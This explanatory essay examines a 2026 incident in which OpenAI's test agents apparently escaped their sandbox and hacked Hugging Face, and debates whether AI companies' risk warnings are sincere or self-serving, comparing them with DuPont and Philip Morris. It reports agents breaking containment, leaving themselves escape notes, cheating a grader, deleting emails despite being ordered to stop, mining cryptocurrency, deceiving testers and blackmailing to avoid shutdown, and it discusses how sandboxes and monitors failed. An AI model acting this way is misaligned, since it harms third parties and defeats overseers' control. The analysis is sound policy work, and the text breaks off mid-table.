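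Four months before the July break-in, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, described three recent cases in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026). An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she told it to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger called three cases in three weeks a pattern, although they can't show a rising rate unless we know how many agents were running. He warned that an agent could now do anything a person can do on a computer, and the break-in supports this warning. He also wrote that AI systems were resisting shutdown and that an AI takeover was getting closer, but the break-in did little to test either claim.

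Seth Herd, a less prominent writer, came closest to forecasting the summer's events. In the discussion of *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, from November 2025, Herd expected decision-makers to push ahead with flawed AI systems instead of admitting a mistake, and expected some disasters or near misses to go viral. That is closer to what happened than most stories about superintelligence.

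In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo argues that because people who feared AI predicted an escape, their other predictions, including agents that copy themselves across the internet, are now more likely too. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one successful prediction should raise our confidence in the others. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that agents stay within their instructions, 30 percent that they cheat on tasks but go no further, and 20 percent that they cheat now and will resist human control later. Suppose also that an event like July's had a 5 percent chance if agents stay within their instructions and a 60 percent chance if they cheat, whether or not they will later resist.

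After July, confidence that agents stay within their instructions should fall to about 8 percent. Confidence that they only cheat should rise to 55 percent, and confidence that they will later resist should rise to 37 percent. So Pueyo is right about the direction of the change. But cheating alone is still favoured over later resistance by three to two, as before, because what happened in July was equally likely under both. To tell them apart, we would need another kind of evidence, such as an agent that fights a shutdown.

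Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who takes these risks seriously, has warned people who share his concern not to overclaim. Astral Codex Ten quotes him saying he suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. If he is right, the intrusion can't show that such training fails.

### Warnings from outside the companies

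Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was formerly an unpaid member of OpenAI's board. In September 2024 she told a Senate committee that the leading companies were trying to build machines that could outthink any human, and did not know whether they could steer them. She was not referring to a particular accident. After the intrusion, Toner (2026) wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one.

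Toner's main concern was a gap in policy. The White House had begun, in effect, to require safety tests before a company widely released a powerful model. But one of the two models in the July attack was an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally, so a pre-release test would have come too late. She wrote that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or the government. She suggested running the existing pre-release tests every quarter on each company's best in-house models. Later, she thought, regulators could borrow from banking, where government examiners work inside the offices of major banks.

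*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, also called for safeguards on what companies do with advanced models in private. The Center is best known for its work on voting and the courts. Such a rule would mainly burden frontier developers and would hardly affect a start-up that downloads someone else's model.

Krueger goes much further. He wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs, and thinks prosecutors should consider charges against people who build systems that could go rogue. No AI company could profit from these measures, so whatever his motives, he isn't helping an incumbent keep out competitors. He also accuses Anthropic of promoting a misleading story about a "race to the top".

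Working outside the companies does not make someone independent of them. Krueger was once an intern at Google DeepMind. Apollo works with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tailscale. London Tech Week describes Apollo as building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents, so alarm about agents is good for its business.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists AWS, Meta, Microsoft, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving among the institute's donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Moskovitz, the early Anthropic investor. Security engineers from frontier companies sat on one of the institute's task forces. The report doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic as donors, though some donors chose to stay anonymous.

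These ties create conflicting incentives. Meta's chief executive and Microsoft both supported open models in July, so a think tank trying to please them would have little reason to help Anthropic restrict such models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the institute also surveyed 111 national security experts, who worried that the US government's dependence on the AI industry's expertise left it open to regulatory capture. An industry front would be unlikely to publish that finding.

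Views from other fields are useful here, especially from computer security, which dealt with break-ins long before AI agents existed. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives a company little reason to impose safety controls on its own. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argue that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight but not panic. They accept that agents have done damage but don't accept the talk of extinction, a narrower position than Krueger's.

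Agreement among outsiders also counts for less if they all rely on the same evidence. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* collects warnings from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the late Henry Kissinger, among others. But many of the article's examples of uncontrolled behaviour come from tests that AI companies ran or reported themselves.

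Sometimes it is hard to tell who is behind a warning. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Alexander was delighted by the letter, but he thought there was about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it, with safety groups as figureheads.

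### Whether a break-in is good advertising

Some people suspect that OpenAI staged or exaggerated the intrusion to show off its models. Haggstrom reports that the Swedish robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström suggested in a newspaper interview that it might have been a PR stunt, and that after he criticised her, an academic computer scientist wrote to him to defend the idea.

The journalist Casey Newton replied to this view in late July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton had posted online about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One reader called the story a marketing pitch. Newton thought this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had not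 noticed for several days, and law enforcement was involved. He conceded that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that this would outweigh the risk of a model it couldn't control.

Newton compares the sceptics to climate deniers who say that scientists are in it for the money, but unlike OpenAI, climate scientists don't sell what they warn about. His point about OpenAI's own safety framework is stronger. Under that framework, a model counts as a "critical" risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Newton thought the July attack seemed to meet that description. A company inventing a story to impress customers would be unlikely to choose one that might require it to stop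 development.

Customers also had reason to worry. Jake Williams, a security researcher, asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if, as he suspected, its controls had failed. A House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Altman later said that OpenAI had paused training. Kahn and Forlini noted the day after OpenAI's announcement that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had called for new rules, though one would expect OpenAI to do so if it had staged the incident to win regulation.

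OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have staged the intrusion, but that doesn't show it was being candid. Hugging Face had already gone public, and Alexander raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed because investigators would have found out anyway. The argument from embarrassment is also much weaker for warnings that a company issues when it chooses. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that a model facing shutdown had resorted to blackmail in a safety test. The scenario was invented and the model harmed nobody, so publishing the result was far less embarrassing than admitting to a break-in.

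### Motive and truth

A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. The motive matters more when we have to take the company's word. Amodei's forecasts about future models rest largely on his own judgement, so it is reasonable to discount them for his interest in the outcome. Other evidence doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic or OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded unsanctioned actions by both companies' models during its own tests.

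Other cases are known mainly from a company's own records. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. If a company did distort such a report, fear of lawsuits and lost customers would push it to play incidents down or say nothing. Toner points out that the public learned of the July attack only through voluntary disclosure. Alexander wonders how many such cases nobody has heard about, and the companies may not know either. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what the models can do.

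Motive can also affect how a company tells a true story. Higgins complained that talk of "rogue" agents excuses the companies. An article in The National Interest (2026) argues that when companies describe models as slipping out of control, they tend to stress where the technology is heading instead of their own choices to press on. Newton accepts that OpenAI is responsible, saying it "essentially left its models unattended for days on end". He sees no conflict between blaming the company and believing that its models were not fully under its control.

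## The view that the failures are real and the telling is self-serving

Newton was answering people who thought the July intrusion was a stunt. Other critics agree with him that it was real and serious but object to how OpenAI told the story. They think OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly, presented the result as a sign of how powerful its models were, and so pointed lawmakers towards the wrong remedy.

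The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) made this case in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. She sorted the reactions by how people explained the incident. Enthusiasts, including Hugging Face's own chief executive, thought it happened because OpenAI's models were so good. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, also stressed the models' power, but took it as a reason to ban superintelligence. Many security specialists thought it happened because OpenAI was bad at its job, and Klonick largely agreed.

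### An apology that advertises

OpenAI's statement of 21 July did admit that the company had reduced the models' refusals for the test, but Klonick objects to its emphasis. She thinks OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they broke out of containment, when it could have described negligence or a badly configured sandbox. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it brought Hugging Face into a programme that offers the same models for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used the announcement to argue that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Klonick thinks OpenAI made the best of a crisis, not that it staged the attack.

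She calls this criti-hype, a term from *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. It means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that a warning about a technology's dangers also advertises its power. Vice, introducing a podcast episode on the idea, joked that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

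The writer Cory Doctorow took up the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Belshaw explains in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that one of Doctorow's regular targets is the "mind-control ray", the overblown idea that Meta's technology can make people buy almost anything. A critic who warns the public about the ray repeats the claim that attracts Meta's investors.

Criti-hype fits the July case less neatly. The ray is hype because it doesn't work as claimed, whereas OpenAI's models really did break into another company. Even Pixel Envy's sceptical *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* says Hugging Face provided plenty of evidence for a severe breach with limited human involvement. Any hype was therefore in how the event was explained. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that critical researchers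 prefer the latest hyped technology to things that are already hurting people. The July intrusion had a victim, so it is a proper subject even by that standard.

OpenAI's later account, the August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is harder to call an advertisement. It grouped OpenAI's planned changes under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response, so most of them concerned the company's own practices. OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to information about the attack. Newton (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no one had required OpenAI to publish so much. But OpenAI also presented its own failure as a lesson for everybody by calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Klonick was writing about the July statement, which her description fits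 much better than the August report.

### The engineers' explanation

Klonick cites two security specialists who blamed the test set-up. Dan Guido, of the firm Trail of Bits, said OpenAI's containment had failed while its safeguards were switched off. Williams, of IANS Research, who had doubted OpenAI's controls from the start, said that anyone who reports that a model escaped the sandbox is admitting they built the sandbox wrong.

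In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) faults OpenAI for letting all the agents reach a shared component with network access, although it had separated them from one another. Web browsers face a similar problem because they constantly run code from strangers. Their designers assume that some of it will eventually break out of its sandbox, so they add more barriers and alarms to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI had not planned for a breakout, even though it was testing a model trained to find and exploit security flaws.

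Others found different mistakes. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although an agent can acquire new capabilities and create new risks during a long task. A writer for WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, heard OpenAI present its findings at the Black Hat conference and concluded that "rogue agent" was the wrong diagnosis. For instance, someone had forgotten to supply a file that one task required, and the agents looked for another way to finish.

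Hugging Face made mistakes too. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the company's software detected the pattern of an attack but didn't send an urgent enough alert to bring in a person in time. Kyle Ryan of the start-up Pensar judged the episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The techniques were old and the agent made a lot of noise. Ryan was impressed, though, by its autonomy and endurance.

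The best-known line of this kind came from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who told CNBC that the "front door was left open". He was talking about accounts at other companies that the agents had used along the way, not the whole affair. In July he had told WNYC, in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, that, as far as anyone could tell, the model "went off and did this hack all by itself". The two statements are compatible, since a model can act on its own and still benefit from poor security.

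### The door and the model

Klonick ends her article with the same image, saying that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" and that Congress should regulate the door. Does that conflict with the explanation that the models chose to leave?

The leaky sandbox and the models' behaviour both caused the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have prevented it by putting a model that respects limits in the same sandbox, or by putting the July models in a sandbox with no way out. The experts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) accordingly found gaps in security, monitoring and alignment.

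The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions by exploiting flaws in its software, which sounds more like picking a weak lock than walking through an open door. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests the hacking abilities of new models, argued in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out, "but they did it anyway". People can dispute the word "understood". But carelessness with ordinary software usually leads to a leak or a crash, and the software doesn't then look for a way into somebody else's network.

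If the bad configuration was the only cause, fixing it should have ended the trouble. OpenAI unintentionally tested this in early July. After the agents overloaded a shared server, OpenAI staff patched the flaws they found and deleted the agents' messages. According to WeLiveSecurity, when the runs resumed, the agents found another unknown flaw and got out again. Horatau could fairly reply that OpenAI had patched individual flaws but left the faulty design in place. Still, the agents kept looking for flaws, and a better sandbox would contain that tendency without removing it.

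In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a PR opportunity. He compares the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended. OpenAI can now add a line to the test forbidding agents to steal the answers, but no one can list every unwanted method in advance.

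This is close to Newton's position in Platformer, that a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control. The law has long treated owners of dangerous animals in much the same way. If a tiger gets out and injures people, its owner usually has to pay for the injuries, and blaming the animal is no defence. The owner's responsibility is heavy because tigers do things their owners don't want.

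Newton's reply works well against people who say there is nothing to worry about because agents have no intentions. As Pixel Envy observed, though, he was mostly answering pseudonymous, non-expert users of a social network. His reply is weaker against Klonick, who accepts that the incident vindicates some of the safety researchers' fears. She goes too far, however, when she writes that the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners. It does show that, but the firm in question had also built something that exploited those lapses by itself.

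### What "rogue" does to the blame

Writing in Techdirt, Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue", but he takes the incidents seriously and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown. Fortune's Kamal Ahmed is more suspicious of the companies. In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) argues that such language is convenient for them because people who think of agents as autonomous will hold the builders less responsible. He borrows the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" to describe how designer, deployer, client and user can each blame another.

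Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who told the BBC that the agents in "the Anthropic case" had done exactly what humans told them to. That can't be true of the British government tests that Ahmed later describes. The testers reported that an agent running on an Anthropic model had deceived people "without specific prompting".

The argument about language got much louder at the end of August, when the podcaster Patel (2026) retold the OpenAI story in what he called plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described groups of agents that had left messages for one another in shared software as three "civilizations", cast two of the agents as Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and wrote that agents that found the messages "became giddy with excitement". Seth called this dangerously misleading. His reply, which Marcus (2026) reprints in *Dwarkesh Patels’s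 wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, said that agents do not experience anything, and that pretending otherwise distracts from the lax sandbox, misrepresents why the agents acted, and encourages calls for AI rights. The economist Christian Catalini thought people should look at the race between the companies, which rewards neglecting security.

*Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes an addendum in which Patel answered that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "collaboration" when the behaviour made no sense without them. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) agreed that OpenAI must stay accountable but defended the metaphor because it helped people without technical training see why they should worry.

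Some of Patel's words are easier to defend than others. The logs can't show that an agent felt "giddy", but "trying to reach the internet" describes a pattern of behaviour. That phrase is useful because an engineer who reads it will expect another attempt after the first route closes. Seth's own comparison supports the same forecast. He wrote that agents follow their code just as water finds its way down a slope, and if someone blocks the water's path, it will find another.

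Patel's essay also criticises OpenAI for setting impossible tasks and for using a grader that didn't check for cheating.

Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found no tendency for company leaders to use human-sounding language and their critics to avoid it. We would expect that pattern if companies were promoting such language to escape blame. Altman insisted the technology is a tool, while an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" recommended thinking of "guys living in computers". At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing", and Henry Shevlin warned that people who see agents as mere tools will underestimate them. Ahmed may be right that the word "rogue" helps the companies, but that doesn't show they chose it for that purpose. The word probably wouldn't help them much in court. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, whom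 The Next Web cites, expects the company operating an agent to be fully liable for what it does.

### More regulation, of a different kind

Klonick worries that lawmakers who accept OpenAI's picture of an overpowering machine will resort to a kill switch. She notes that the government already has something like one, since in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. She also warns that rules are hard to replace once companies have built their compliance around them. For example, websites still show cookie notices, though these do little good.

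She would rather have the following:

| Remedy | What it might have done in July |
|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Forced OpenAI to disclose the attack once it knew, and perhaps earlier warning signs |
| Independent audits of containment and testing | Found the shared component before the agents did |
| Liability for harm to third parties | Given OpenAI a financial reason to build a better sandbox, and Hugging Face a clear claim |
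| Security standards for internal tests | Required more barriers and closer monitoring |

The facts support her doubts about kill switches. Kahn writes that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were behind the attack, and until then it would not have known to use a switch. Earlier reports might have helped. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say that an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May.

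Her claim that talk of existential danger leads lawmakers to the wrong rules is weaker, because people who fear the models can want much the same law as people who fear the companies that own them. By her own summary, the kill-switch bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents, which is one of the remedies she wants. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, was alarmed by the models themselves and also asked for mandatory logging and incident reports.

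Klonick, like Sacks, distrusts the companies' warnings and favours liability. But Sacks wants to keep government out of AI development, while Klonick wants it to inspect the tests that frontier developers run in private. Erickson's objection that fixed costs favour large firms would apply to her audits unless lawmakers limited them to companies that run tests as dangerous as OpenAI's.

Other writers share this suspicion and also want stronger government. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press's obsession with doomsday hides the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, comes closer to alleging regulatory capture, because he sees the immediate danger as letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Even Newton, in *The AI safety vibe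 shift* (2026), conceded that critics could reasonably accuse the companies of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture.

Schneier is the exception. He considers kill switches, export controls and pauses futile, because they mostly stop at national borders and don't affect models that people run on their own computers. He thinks only global regulation would work, and it seems out of reach. Until then, he wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills, so that defenders can use them. Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American closed models refused to help.

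## What each reading predicts, with two earlier industries as tests

All three readings can accommodate a genuine break-in, a worried chief executive and a rule that would suit Anthropic, so collecting more examples of these won't settle much. To choose between the readings, we need evidence that is likely under one and unlikely under another. Four kinds are worth looking for:

| Evidence | If the warnings respond to real incidents | If they are a bid for protective rules | If the incidents are real but the telling is self-serving |
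|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects and confirms incidents | Victims and governments find some cases first, and their findings match the company's account | Most cases come from the company's own tests and look smaller once outsiders investigate | Outsiders confirm the harm but find more mistakes by the company than it had stressed |
| Whom the requested rules burden | Mostly companies with the most dangerous systems, including the one asking | Mostly rivals, start-ups and open-weight developers | Model developers in general, with little inspection of the company's own tests |
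| What the company does at its own expense | Delays products or accepts outside checks before any law requires it | Little, unless its rivals must pay as well | Pays for visible repairs after a failure |
| When it warns | After incidents and jumps in capability, even if the warning hurts sales | Before votes, share sales and rivals' releases | When it has a failure to explain |

The predictions overlap in places. A frightened company might also wait for a rule that binds its rivals, as with Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown. Timing is hard to interpret because lawmakers tend to write bills soon after incidents, so a warning in the same week fits every reading. Timing is more informative when the danger gives a company reason to speak and its commercial needs give it reason not to, for example if it stops mentioning a risk once a rule addressing that risk would hurt its own sales.

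### How much one observation can show

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | hypothesis 1) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis 2)

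A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two readings unchanged. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) develops this approach for case studies, where nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes. The probabilities are degrees of belief that are reasonable given the limited information we have.

The two hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, which rules out "sincere" and "self-interested" as a pair, since one executive can be both. In the example below, a company is sincere if it would ask for the same rule even without gaining an advantage over its rivals, and strategic if it would not. All the numbers are invented.

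| Observation | Hypotheses compared | Probability under the first | Probability under the second | Ratio | Confidence in the first, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders confirm an incident that the company cites | Incident as described, or exaggerated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| The same | Company sincere, or strategic | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% |
| The company backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals | Company sincere, or strategic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
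| The company backs no such rule | Company sincere, or strategic | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |

Outside confirmation is strong but not conclusive evidence about the incident, because investigators can miss an exaggeration, especially if they depend on the company's logs. It is almost useless as evidence of motive, because an opportunist would also gladly cite a real incident.

Support for an expensive rule is better evidence of motive, but a strategic company might back one to win goodwill, so the example gives that a probability of 0.2 instead of zero. The last row follows from the one above it, because if backing such a rule counts in a company's favour, failing to back one must count against it.

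People can agree on a ratio and still disagree about the conclusion. Someone who was only 10 percent confident that the incident was as described would be about 31 percent confident after the confirmation, and would still think the description was probably wrong.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If two groups of investigators confirm an incident independently, their ratios of 4 multiply to 16. If both groups relied on the same company logs, the second report adds little and the combined ratio stays close to 4.

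### When a cost is evidence of sincerity

The third row of that table relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter someone who didn't mean what they said. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, applies the idea to AI, mainly to help governments judge intentions and avoid escalating by accident. It treats a pledge as credible if the person making it will lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down.

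A company can back its warnings with several kinds of sacrifice. It can publicly promise to stop training any model that reaches a stated level of danger, so that continuing would damage its reputation. It can take an immediate loss by scrapping a finished product, or a recurring one by admitting outside inspectors every year. It can also spend money it may earn back, for instance by building software to monitor its own agents and later selling it to customers. Building such software is weak evidence of sincerity, because an opportunist would make the same investment.

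A company can profit from a rule even if complying costs it money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit rule costs a frontier developer $50 million a year but drives out a rival, whose customers then bring the developer $200 million in extra profit. The developer ends up $150 million better off, so its support for the rule is very weak evidence of whether it fears its own models.

Signals can also be noisy, as CSET acknowledges. A company may hold back a new model because it fears the model, lacks the computers to serve it to everyone, or wants to build demand.

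Most industries facing regulation play down the dangers of their products. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a powerful industry in that position has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. A company that advertises the danger of its own product is therefore unusual, but that doesn't prove it is sincere.

DuPont and Philip Morris show why that would be premature. Both eventually asked for rules on products that did serious harm. Outside scientists had established both dangers, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies invent a danger. They do show how a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist, and what evidence it took to tell them apart.

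### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

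DuPont first responded in the usual way, by helping to pay for academic research and asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy. But DuPont also constrained itself a little by promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

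Consumers and regulators didn't wait. Manufacturers began removing CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and US regulators then restricted that use. This left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation.

DuPont's scientists had found several replacements by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs were on sale. In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont then stopped funding its research on alternatives.

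In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont specialists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise.

DuPont announced its new position that September. It still saw "no immediate hazard" at current emission levels, but thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide because scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth. It also said substitutes could be available in volume within about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulation had provided.

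Those incentives mattered a great deal to DuPont. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while the cheap product remained legal. The substitutes were also hard to make, and each required investing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont supported international limits because it expected a competitive advantage. They don't endorse a popular theory that DuPont acted because its patents were expiring, and company officials denied that theory.

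DuPont asked for weaker regulation than the environmental groups did. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. The company backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century, partly because it feared a stricter American law. Greenpeace, an opponent of the company, quotes it in *Du Pont* as insisting that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

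Then, in March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

One DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may well be true, but managers had already decided in 1986 that the future lay in substitutes. DuPont later told Congress that it had responded to rapid advances in the science and developed alternatives. Smith (1998) analysed the ethics of the company's strategy and also found that DuPont's reasoning had changed with the facts, but thought that it had put shareholders first throughout.

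By 1986 the science and the profits both favoured limits, so the switch doesn't show which mattered more. The dispute that followed is more revealing. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do much less damage to ozone but still do some. When environmental groups called for a ban on many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that other technologies could not yet replace them.

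DuPont had a respectable argument, since losing HCFCs too early might have kept customers on CFCs for longer. But despite its new concern for the ozone layer, the company became noticeably more cautious about regulation when the product at risk was one it hoped to sell. By 1991 it had accepted regulation of the most harmful substitutes. That year, it urged the US government to phase out CFCs sooner, which would also bring forward the market for their replacements.

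Congress gave DuPont only part of what it wanted. It taxed the windfall profits from the restricted supply of CFCs and set an eventual end date for the most widely used HCFC. Electronics firms also upset DuPont's plan to sell them a substitute by learning to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or not to clean them at all. The clearest losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that couldn't make the substitutes.

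Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. They advise regulators to look for and recruit companies that would gain from a rule the public needs. Three decades after DuPont's announcement, researchers documented the ozone layer's recovery, which INSEAD (2026) attributes partly to the phase-out. Governments would have made a serious mistake if they had rejected the limits because DuPont would profit.

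The closest parallel in AI is a rule against open-weight models. Like CFCs, they are cheap and several suppliers compete to offer them, while closed models resemble the expensive substitutes. The parallel fails in several ways, though:

- **The safer product.** Chemists could measure how much better the substitutes were. One HCFC, for example, had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of a common CFC. Nobody has a comparable figure for closed and open-weight models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed.
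- **The company's own sacrifice.** DuPont gave up a product of which it was the leading maker. A rule against open weights would not take any product away from a company that sells only closed models.
- **Outside measurement.** Researchers could fly through the Antarctic stratosphere and measure the chlorine compounds for themselves. The evidence about an AI agent is often in its developer's logs.
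- **Enforcement.** Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the industry, and making the chemicals took a factory. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights.

DuPont also argued for more than a decade that regulators should wait, and only then asked for limits. The AI companies warned about their technology much earlier in its commercial life.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

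In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that regulates medicines, claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that authority. Soon after winning, Philip Morris began asking Congress for a new law that would let the FDA regulate tobacco. Congress passed such a law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009.

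By then the danger was clearly real, not a marketing invention. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA could get new control over tobacco* put the toll at about 400,000 American deaths a year. The industry had spent decades disputing the evidence. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that tobacco companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive, while their trade body warned in an internal memo that addiction was a prosecutor's "most potent weapon". In May 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law, and found that they had known their statements were false.

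Philip Morris's reasons for changing its mind are unusually well documented, because a 1998 legal settlement forced tobacco companies to release internal documents. McDaniel and Malone drew on about 3,000 of them for their 2005 paper, *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They found that the company wanted above all to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale.

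Philip Morris used twelve focus groups to test possible explanations for its new support for FDA regulation. People found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company decided to emphasise stability and predictability, along with keeping cigarettes for informed adults. In a company poll, telling people that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation cut the share with an unfavourable view of the company from 50 to 35 percent. Executives told the board that some regulation was inevitable and that the Congress of 2001 would write milder rules than a later one.

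*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes a 1999 internal presentation from Philip Morris, which was still fighting the FDA in court at the time. The presentation described it as "desirable" to work with regulators on questions such as how to measure harm reduction.

The company's wishes were specific, so we can compare them with the law that Congress passed eight years later:

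| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
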